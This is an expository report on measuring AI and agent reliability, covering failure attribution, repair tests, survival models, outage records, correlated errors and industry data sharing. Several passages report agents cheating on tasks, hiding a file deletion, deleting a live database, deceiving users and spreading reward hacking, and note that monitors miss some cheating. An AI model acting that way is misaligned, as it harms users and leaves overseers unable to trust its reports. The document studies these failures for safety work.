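Part of that advantage may arise because none of the competing models took the weather into account. The researchers fitted every model to the first 180 seconds, of which 80 had bad weather, and predicted the last 20 seconds, all of which had bad weather. A model with one constant rate averages over good and bad weather, so it will predict too few errors at the end. A Poisson model with a separate rate for each kind of weather would be a fairer comparison.

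Confounding would also be a bigger problem on real roads. In the simulator, the researchers know that they caused the detection errors. On a road, fog could disturb the detectors and the localisation module at the same time, and the timing would make it look as if one error had caused the other.

The researchers have not yet applied the method to real driving. Some public data sets cover single modules and others, such as California's disengagement reports, cover whole cars, but they do not link the two. To study how errors spread in actual use, researchers would need test-car logs that record the weather and time every module's errors on the same clock.

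### Locating the decisive mistake in an agent's log

An AI agent's log can contain hundreds of steps, and a failure often becomes visible long after the mistake that caused it. Suppose an AI travel agent misreads a date at step 4, books the flight at step 12, skips its final check at step 15 and reports success at step 20. The customer sees the wrong ticket only at the end.

Researchers usually look for the earliest mistake that caused the failure, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the mistake step. Others look for the decisive step, defined as one whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one run may fit this definition. In the travel example, the agent could have avoided the failure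 by reading the date correctly or carrying out the final check.

Choosing the earliest step identifies a single cause for each log, but that step is not always the best one to fix. One reliable check at the end might catch wrong dates, airports and names.

Data sets differ in what they label, as *DCFA* (2026) and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describe:

| Data set | What the labels mark |
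|---|---|
| Who&When | The agent and step responsible for the failure |
| TRAIL | Every error in the log |
| AgentErrorBench | Mistakes that set off further errors |
| MAST | The kind of failure |

Labelled logs are scarce because people have to read each log closely to label it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls the labels costly and often ambiguous, since finding the decisive step may take expert knowledge of the task. One data set used in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) has 184 failed runs from two agent systems. AgenTracer is a language model trained on about 2,500 labelled failures to find decisive mistakes.

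Automatic methods still make many errors. Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025) tested three methods, which gave language models the whole log at once, gave it to them one step at a time, or had them repeatedly choose which half contained the mistake. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps. With two agents, a random guess would be right half the time.

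Newer methods give the model more help. AgentRx has a language model write rules that a correct run should follow, checks each step against them, and passes the violations to another model to judge. But *DCFA*, from September 2026, reports that existing methods still do worse on long logs, where people most need help.

Errors in tracing failures to their causes also distort the totals for each cause. Suppose a planning agent causes 80 of 100 failures and a coding agent causes 20, and a tool identifies the right agent 70% of the time. It will correctly attribute 14 failures to the coding agent and wrongly attribute another 24 to it, so the coding agent will appear to cause 38% of failures instead of 20%. If people check a random sample of the tool's answers, they can measure its accuracy and correct the totals. In this example, the coding agent's corrected share is (0.38 − 0.30) / (0.70 −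 0.30) = 20%.

Developers can test whether a suspected mistake caused a failure by correcting that step and running the agent again from there. Because a language model's output varies, the agent might succeed on a second attempt without the correction, so developers also need to rerun it with the mistake left in. If 14 of 20 corrected runs succeed but only 2 of 20 uncorrected ones do, the mistake very probably contributed to the failure. Outside researchers could run the same test if developers published the model version, the prompts and the tools' outputs with each log.

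### Testing a diagnosis with a repair

A repair tests a diagnosis in actual use. If outdated documents cause many of a chatbot's failures, removing them should reduce those failures and leave the others much as they were. Suppose the company counts failures in 100,000 requests before the repair and 100,000 after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures involving outdated documents | 24 | 6 |
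| Other failures | 16 | 15 |

If the repair had no effect, chance would produce a split as uneven as 24 to 6 only about once in 700 times. If the other failures had also fallen by three-quarters, easier requests would be a more likely explanation than the repair. The people who classify the failures should not know which ones came after the repair, because they may expect to see fewer of the kind it was meant to fix.

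Timing can make a useless repair look effective. A system that averages 10 failures a month will have 16 or more in about one month in 20 by chance. If engineers make a repair after such a month, failures will probably fall by more than a third even if the repair does nothing.

The most convincing test is to send a random half of the requests to the repaired version and the rest to the old one over the same period. Both versions then receive similar requests from similar users, which removes the confounding. If the failures are dangerous, keeping the old version running may be wrong, and a comparison before and after the repair may be the best available evidence.

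### Failure analysis before and after release

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for thinking about causes before failures happen. Engineers list the ways in which each part of a system could fail, with the causes, effects, warning signs and controls. Rong Pan and colleagues adapt it to AI, with entries such as these:

| Failure mode | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
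|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Timeouts, changed interfaces | More tool errors, longer runs | Monitoring, automatic cut-offs |
| Outdated or poisoned memory | Old entries never expire | Repeated unsupported claims | Filtering, expiry dates |
| Information lost between agents | Repeated summarising | Important facts missing after a handover | Fewer handovers, original excerpts |
| Unsafe action | Unclear instructions, too many permissions | Attempts to delete data | Fewer permissions, human confirmation |

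In traditional FMEA, engineers score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to set priorities. This can rank a frequent nuisance (2 × 8 × 4 = 64) above a rare but catastrophic failure (10 × 1 × 5 = 50), so engineers should review the most severe failures whatever their total. The frequency score is also a guess until field data replace it.

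After release, engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). They record each failure, look for its cause, make a repair and check whether the failure rate falls. If it doesn't, they reopen the case. They can also add any new failure mode to the FMEA so that they account for it in the next design.

For AI, Rong Pan and colleagues count retraining, new policies and tighter permissions as repairs. They want each log to link exposure, the task and the system version to the information retrieved, the tools used, changes to memory, human interventions and any corrective action. If a system can modify itself, they would treat every change it keeps as a repair, with its own version number and independent tests. They would also require a person to confirm important changes.

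Companies could make these records more useful by publishing the repairs that failed as well as those that worked. A repair that leaves the failure rate unchanged is evidence against the diagnosis behind it, and publishing it could save another developer from making the same mistake.

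## Failure data for language models and AI agents

A language model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Rabanser and colleagues note that answers can differ even at a temperature of zero, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. One attempt at a task is therefore weak evidence of whether the model will succeed on the next attempt.

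Many failures also look like successes. An invented citation resembles a real one, and an agent can pass an automatic check without doing the work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but an audit of every run found that some passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models had solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the automatic check alone would have wrongly recorded more than a third of the passes as successes.

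Tasks also vary widely in difficulty. An agent may book a thousand flights without trouble and then fail every time a passenger has two surnames. Developers often replace the model, its instructions or its tools, so each version may be in use too briefly to produce much data.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Testers can separate luck from difficulty by giving an agent the same task several times. They can then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, while a company that sends the agent the same kind of refund request every day needs a high pass^5.

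The average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs. If all tasks are alike, it will succeed eight times in a row 0.9^8 = 43% of the time. If it never fails on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, the figure is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^8 = 58%

Multiplying the average by itself gives too low a figure whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and in practice they differ a lot. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been all successes or all failures.

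To estimate pass^k, a tester takes every possible group of k runs of a task and calculates the share in which all succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. With only five runs per task, a tester can't estimate pass^8 without assuming something about how difficulty varies.

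Repeating tasks leaves fewer runs for new ones. In the example with two kinds of task, one run on each of 800 different tasks would measure the average success rate with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Eight runs on each of 100 tasks would give a standard error of 1.4 points, the same as one run on each of about 450 tasks. A tester who treated the repeated runs as 800 independent ones would overstate the precision of the result.

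### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to measure how reliably agents work. They took four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and defined twelve measures:

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
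| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results when it does |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because an average would hide rare disasters.

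The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. It had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so the researchers used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, and again with five rewordings of the instructions.

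Accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score. Over 24 months the score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The dimensions moved at different speeds:

- Consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats. Rewording the instructions hurt some of them more, which is odd, since a broken tool seems the harder problem.
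- Stated confidence came closer to actual success rates. On GAIA, though, it became no better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it became worse.
- The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The consistency score is the same for steady failure and steady success, so these results don't mean that newer agents fail almost as often as older ones. An agent whose success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90% keeps a score of 0.64, although its chance of five successes in a row rises from almost zero to 59%. If its success rate rises only to 50%, its score falls to 0, even though users are better off.

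Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover few of the tasks agents do, that the same models could give different results in another set-up, and that a language model judged the safety violations. The tasks are also simulated. An operator could calculate the same measures for actual use by rerunning a random sample of customers' requests in a copy of its system, where a repeated refund would cost nothing.

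### How the chance of failure changes during a task

Survival models describe how the chance of still being free of failure falls with time or length. The simplest one is the constant rate per minute of human task time that Ord first suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. If h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the agent succeeds with probability p at a length of h × ln p / ln 0.5, which is about h/70 for 99%.

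A later fit to METR's data used a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate is proportional to t^(k−1). A k of 1 gives a constant rate, a lower k a falling one and a higher k a rising one. Ord reports that k clusters around 0.6 for AI models and is about 0.37 for people. For an agent that succeeds half the time on 8-hour tasks, the two curves give:

| Required success rate | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
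|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

If an agent's failure rate falls during a task, short tasks look worse, because failures are concentrated at the start and even a brief task exposes the agent to most of the risk.

As Zhao proved, a k below 1 across tasks of mixed difficulty doesn't show that the failure rate falls within a task. Researchers can test whether it does by running each task repeatedly. If the rate is constant within each task, four runs carry four times the risk of one run, however much the tasks differ. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of four straight successes should then be a quarter of the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding once. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found that it was shorter by a factor of only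 2.3 to 2.4. Since the factor should be 4^(1/k), this implies a k of about 1.6, so the failure rate would rise by about half each time the agent got twice as far into the task. An anonymous paper that Zhao also cites independently reached a similar conclusion.

So the same test results have supported a constant, a falling and a rising failure rate. The repeated runs are the best of this evidence because they allow for differences in difficulty. But they assume that a longer task doesn't make its opening steps harder, and Zhao's experiments found that it did. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the main reason. On one of the two models, methods that used only the final result of each task also gave a higher k than methods that followed the run step by step. The failure rate therefore probably rises less within a task than a k of 1.6 suggests.

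*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also found that success rates fall faster with task length than they would if errors at each step were independent. It concludes that errors at different steps are positively correlated, and that this makes long tasks much more likely to fail. But when every step must succeed, positive correlation makes a long task less likely to fail. If each of ten steps fails 5% of the time, the agent completes 60% of tasks when the errors are independent and 95% when they always occur together. A better explanation would be that later steps are harder than earlier ones.

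### Contradictions in long conversations

Researchers can observe the turn at which a conversation fails, so they don't have to infer it from tasks of different lengths. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the chance that a conversation gets past a given turn without failing. At each turn with a failure, researchers multiply the previous estimate by the share of the remaining conversations that got through that turn. Suppose two of ten conversations fail at turn 3, three users leave after turn 5, and one of the remaining five conversations fails at turn 6. The estimated chance of getting past turn 6 is 8/10 × 4/5 = 64%. Counting three failures in ten conversations would give 70%, which is too high because it counts the three conversations whose users left as getting past turn 6.

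*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) compared three survival models for predicting when a language model would first contradict itself, using 36,951 turns of adversarial questioning of nine language models. A Cox model assumes that a condition, such as an abrupt change of subject, multiplies the risk by the same factor at every turn. An accelerated failure time model assumes that the condition speeds up the whole process, so that one conversation is as likely to have produced a contradiction by turn 4 as another is by turn 8. A random survival forest combines many decision trees.

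The accelerated failure time models predicted best once they allowed changes of subject to affect each language model differently. The effect of these changes varied over the conversation, which violates the Cox model's main assumption. A chatbot's operator could use an accelerated failure time model to estimate the risk of a contradiction at each turn and step in before one occurs. But the questioning was adversarial, so the absolute risks don't apply to conversations with ordinary customers.

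*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a method that is easier to apply to agent logs. It follows agents for up to 20 steps and treats their first "claim", an action that ends the episode, as the event to predict. For each step t that an agent reaches, a logistic regression estimates the chance h(t) that the event happens there:

ln(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α(t) + βx

α(t) lets the risk differ from step to step, and x is a condition such as the model used. If β is 0.69, the condition doubles the odds at every step. An operator could fit this to its own logs, treating the first failure as the event, if the logs recorded the conditions at each step and included the runs that never failed.

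### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A popular model receives so many requests that even rare failures happen often. At a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about a thousand times daily, yet a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss it. If no request fails in such a test, the rule of three only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

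In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test request by measuring the probability that it will produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than only recording whether a response shows it. They can measure this probability even when it is tiny, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for the model to give it.

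They then look at how this probability grows among the riskiest requests. Let p(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. They found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−c)

and estimated the constants C and c from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have a probability of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten, it will be 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The most dangerous request in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no request in the test came close to that.

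To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tried them on two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test requests, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

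Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety because they make a model look safer than it is. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The forecast assumes that requests in real use come from the same population as those in the test. This assumption is its weakest part, because attackers change their requests when one fails and ordinary users move on to new subjects. The forecast also extrapolates from only ten requests, and another test sample could give a noticeably different curve. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword, although a model could give the same help in other words.

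A developer could test the method on actual use by making a forecast from a random sample of one week's requests, then searching the following months of use for the behaviour and comparing the results with the forecast. An outsider would need access to both the requests and the model's probabilities, so the developer would have to run the comparison or give an evaluator that access.

### Outages of language-model services

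Outages are the best-recorded failures of language models, because providers list them on public status pages with start and end times. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, by Chu, Talluri and colleagues, studied eight services from three providers. Its public dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024.

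The mean time between failures and the mean time to repair summarise such a record. Suppose a service has six outages of 90 minutes each in 90 days. It works for about 15 days between outages on average and is available 99.6% of the time. A second service with 18 outages of 30 minutes has the same availability but fails every five days. A person who only wants to ask a question would hardly notice the difference. An agent on a ten-hour job that can't resume after an interruption has about a 3% chance of losing the work with the first service and an 8% chance with the second.

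Status pages describe the service as a whole. OpenAI warns that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. If one model fails for a tenth of customers, the average changes very little. Customers could measure the availability they get by logging their own failed requests, with the time and the model.

Providers' internal records also show why services fail. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause, and that containment times differed markedly from those of other cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. The people classifying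 the incidents agreed closely (a kappa of about 0.89).

People who run open models themselves report similar problems. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 user-reported failures and traced most of them to the surrounding software, settings and deployment rather than to flaws in the model. But users are more likely to report a model that won't start than a false answer, which they may never notice, so the reports can't show which kind of failure is more common.

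### Agents at work

No comparable record exists for the tasks that agents get wrong. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents, shows part of the reason. According to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to judge the results. Developers named reliability as their biggest challenge and dealt with it by limiting the agents' freedom.

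These limits affect what field data can show. If an agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and a reviewer catches 45, customers see a failure rate of 0.5%, while the agent's own rate is 5%. A company that removed the reviewer because of the lower rate would get ten times as many failures as it expected. Recording every correction the reviewer makes would give both rates. Records of ten-step tasks also can't show how an agent would perform on 200-step tasks.

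Public collections describe many failures but don't record how much the systems were used. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and used some form of deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified reports, mostly from software developers' forums, and uses a language model to sort them into types. About 17% of the reports describe destructive actions, and 3.4% describe severe harm. OpenAI's 19 published cases also lack a measure of use.

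Incident collections like the Agent Incident Registry, whose 487 records Kumar and colleagues checked by hand, can easily mislead. In the registry's main group, harm occurred in 8% of records about assistants, 24% of those about partly autonomous systems and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but these figures can't establish that because the records came from different sources. Records about agents that needed a person's approval came almost entirely from researchers reporting weaknesses before anyone was hurt, while far more of those about fully autonomous systems came from actual accidents and attacks.

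The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent. All of the cases start with an attacker, and they cover three of the twelve places in a system where the registry records failures. InjecAgent therefore doesn't test for the registry's 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as the coding agent that deleted a company's live database.

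### Why test results are not field rates

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, in December 2026. The tracker covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using and then finished without reporting the deletion.

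The results range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the models faced the same scenarios, so this is strong evidence that they behave differently in those scenarios. The 62.8% figure doesn't measure how often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on the tasks people give it.

Gray Swan chose situations where cheating is possible and tempting, and gave each the same weight. If only one task in 1,000 is like this in actual use, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 0.06% of tasks. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, close to the 4.1% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but the relevant rate for a company whose work resembled that one scenario would be 100%.

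Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. In Kouremetis's test, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, although four models cheated more under the stricter wording. A company's own instructions could raise or lower its agents' cheating rate by as much.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how much of it is detected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search agents' logs and describes its results as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. If a monitor detects 80% of cheating in a test but only 40% in messier logs from real use, an agent that cheats equally often in both will appear to cheat half as often in real use.

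To turn the tracker's results into a field rate, an operator would need to know how often each kind of temptation arises in its own work. It could estimate this by labeling a random sample of its tasks, then weight the scenario scores by those frequencies, as with an operational profile. It would then have to audit some completed tasks to check the predicted rate.

### When agents fail together

Companies often add a second agent to check the first. If each gets 10% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If the errors have a correlation φ, the probability that both are wrong is

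p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 10% and φ = 0.6, this is 6.4%, so the checker misses more than six times as many errors as multiplying the error rates would predict. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents built on the same model, because such agents tend to fail on the same cases.

Differences in task difficulty alone can cause this, as the example of eight runs in a row showed. Suppose a company runs one agent three times on each task and takes the majority answer. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, the majority is wrong 5.2% of the time. If it always gives the same wrong answer on one task in ten and succeeds on the rest, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single run.

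Using different models to catch each other's mistakes helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models agreed more often if they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, so better models may be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

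Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a larger group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model that matched how often pairs failed together predicted 2.6%. With only 17 such problems, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Checking the answer keys for those problems would also help, because a wrong key makes every model appear to fail.

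*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study in which three automated classifiers made joint errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and 57% of all errors happened while the classifiers agreed. A company that had a person review only the disagreements would have missed those errors. But the classifiers were older kinds of program, and the study didn't test whether sharing a model made the problem worse.

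A single outage can also affect several services. Notebookcheck (2026) points out that a second subscription protects a user only if the two services don't depend on the same infrastructure. It cites a September 2026 incident that affected both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

Communication between agents also makes their results less independent. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents' successes and failures were often more correlated when they debated or passed answers along a chain than when they worked separately. The strength of the effect varied by benchmark.

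Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated, which is more than one would expect. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

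An operator running a network of agents that read each other's output might log 100 cheating agents in a day, all influenced by the same one. Counting them as 100 independent failures would make the failure rate look far more precise than it is, since the next day's count could be zero or 200. Operators can't measure this dependence from each agent's separate failure rate, even if those rates are accurate. They would have to record which agents worked on the same task, which model each one used, and whose output it had read before it failed.

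## Pooling failure data among companies and researchers

A company can keep careful records and still have too few failures to learn much from. Suppose its accounting agent pays 4 of 41,000 invoices twice. Engineers repair it, and the agent pays none of the next 45,000 twice. If the repair did nothing, all four failures would still fall in the first period about 5% of the time. If three companies made the same repair and got the same figures, the chance of all 12 failures coming before an ineffective repair would be about 1 in 7,000.

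Pooling helps even more with rare, expensive failures. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. If one failure in 100 costs $50,000 and the rest cost $20 each, the average is about $520. A company that has recorded 50 failures has a 61% chance of having seen no expensive ones, in which case it would estimate the average at $20. If ten such companies pooled their records, the chance of having no expensive failures in the pool would be less than 1%.

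### Why companies keep failure data private

Sharing failure logs can show rivals what a product can't do, and sharing exposure figures can show them how many people use it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Removing a company's name does little to hide its identity when few companies make the product. In the United States, a file recording 4 million driverless miles a week would almost certainly come from Waymo.

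Delaying the release of data works better against rivals, because usage figures and details of unreleased models lose their commercial value over time. Older data are less useful to a customer choosing a model today, but researchers can still use them to develop methods. Pan and colleagues, for example, based their 2026 analysis of disengagements on records from 2017 to 2019.

Legal liability is harder to deal with. Anonymising the shared copy of a record doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to hand over the original, and an injured person may recognise the case anyway. Delaying release helps only once the deadline for suing has passed, which can take years. Legal protection can do more. For example, a 2005 US law keeps the error reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits, although patients can still use their ordinary medical records as evidence.

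Users' privacy depends on what the company shares. In 2006, the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal far more, and old conversations are just as private as new ones. A company can avoid much of this problem by sharing categories, such as the type of request and failure, instead of text. It can also keep the logs and run researchers' analyses itself, releasing only the totals.

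Anonymising failure data or delaying its release doesn't reduce the work of cleaning it, and anonymising adds to that work. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* began with 5,302 reports from public software projects. A keyword search left 2,176, which the researchers checked by hand, confirming 705 failures, or about one in three. Companies could avoid much of this work by recording failures in a consistent form when they happen.

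### The DR-AIR repository

Zheng and colleagues set up DR-AIR because the few public data sets on AI reliability were scattered across disciplines that use different terms. Anyone can download the data from GitHub, a website for sharing code. Each data set has its own folder, with a text file that explains its source and variables. Numerical data are in CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can open.

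Zheng and colleagues described six data sets when they announced the repository:

| Data set | Type of data | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents up to October 2021 | Text sorted into categories | Mainly news reports |
| Classifiers with unbalanced training data | Continuous scores | Laboratory experiment |
| Image classifier under attack | Failure counts and times | Laboratory experiment |
| Errors in a car's perception modules | Recurrent events | Simulation |
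| Disengagements in California | Recurrent events with mileage | Reports required by law |
| Collisions in California | Recurrent events with mileage | Reports required by law |

None of these data sets came from a company that volunteered its records. They also lack details that some analyses need. The incident file has columns for the company, the algorithm and the cause, but not for the date, the software version or the amount of use. The collision data list the manufacturer but not the individual car, so researchers can't test whether some cars crash more often than others.

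The repository had no data on degradation and very little on hardware when it was published. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues found no field records of language-model agents in it. Its disengagement data can't grow much, because California stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026.

DR-AIR uses GPL-3.0, a software licence. Anyone may copy, change or sell the data, but whoever distributes a changed version must give others the same rights. The licence suits data that are already public. A company that wants to control who sees its records, or to withdraw them later, would need a different arrangement.

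### What a failure record has to contain

The duplicate payments could produce a record like this one, which is invented:

| Field | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | A payment without an approved invoice behind it, as defined before release | Counting the same events at every company |
| Severity | $4,300 paid twice, recovered after six days | Estimating the average cost of a failure |
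| Exposure | 41,000 invoices and 530,000 tool calls that month; this failure came at call 14 of its task | Failure rates, and survival curves within a task |
| Conditions | Scanned invoice in Polish; bank's payment service slow | Finding conditions linked to failure; reweighting for other users |
| Software version | Model 14, instructions 32, payment tool 5.1; may pay up to $5,000 without approval | Comparing versions |
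| Sequence of actions | Call 13 sends the payment but gets no reply; call 14 sends it again; call 17 reports success | Finding the decisive mistake and rerunning the task from there |
| Later repair | From 9 June, every payment carries a unique number, so the bank rejects duplicates | Comparing failure rates before and after |

Monthly exposure belongs in a separate file, with a row for each software version and month, so that months without failures also count. A third file should give the conditions for a random sample of invoices that the agent handled correctly, so that researchers can compare these invoices with the failures.

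Failure reports also need a label for missing information. If a company leaves the severity blank, researchers can't tell whether the failure did no harm or nobody checked. Kumar and colleagues allow for missing information in the Agent Incident Registry's labels.

The supplier could recognise this payment from its date and amount. The company could replace them with the month and a range of $1,000 to $10,000, and researchers could still estimate monthly failure rates. The sequence of actions is harder to anonymise because the agent's messages may quote the invoice. Researchers could plot a survival curve from a list of the types of action, without the text, but they couldn't rerun the task. Pan and colleagues accept that companies may protect sensitive content, as long as enough remains to reconstruct what happened.

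### How aviation and the oil industry share failures

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Airlines have since added a second system, ASIAS, which combines data from their flight recorders with staff reports. Oil companies began a similar project for equipment, called OREDA, in 1981.

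| | NASA's reporting system | ASIAS | OREDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Mainly airlines | Oil and gas companies |
| Who sees the data | The public can search reports after NASA removes names | Analysts at MITRE, a nonprofit; each airline can compare itself with the industry total | Members; others can buy a handbook of combined results |
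| Protection | The FAA waives penalties for many unintended violations reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes | Agreements restrict the data to safety work | The handbook does not identify companies or platforms |
| What it has achieved | Over two million reports, and warnings about hazards | Rates of risky events per flight, which show whether safety measures work | Failure rates for equipment such as pumps and valves, and the basis for an international standard on recording failures |

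NASA's system is a good model for learning about new kinds of failure because it protects the people who report them. An engineer at an AI company could use a similar system to report a near miss that the company would rather not publicise. ASIAS and OREDA are better models for measuring failure rates because they also collect data on exposure.

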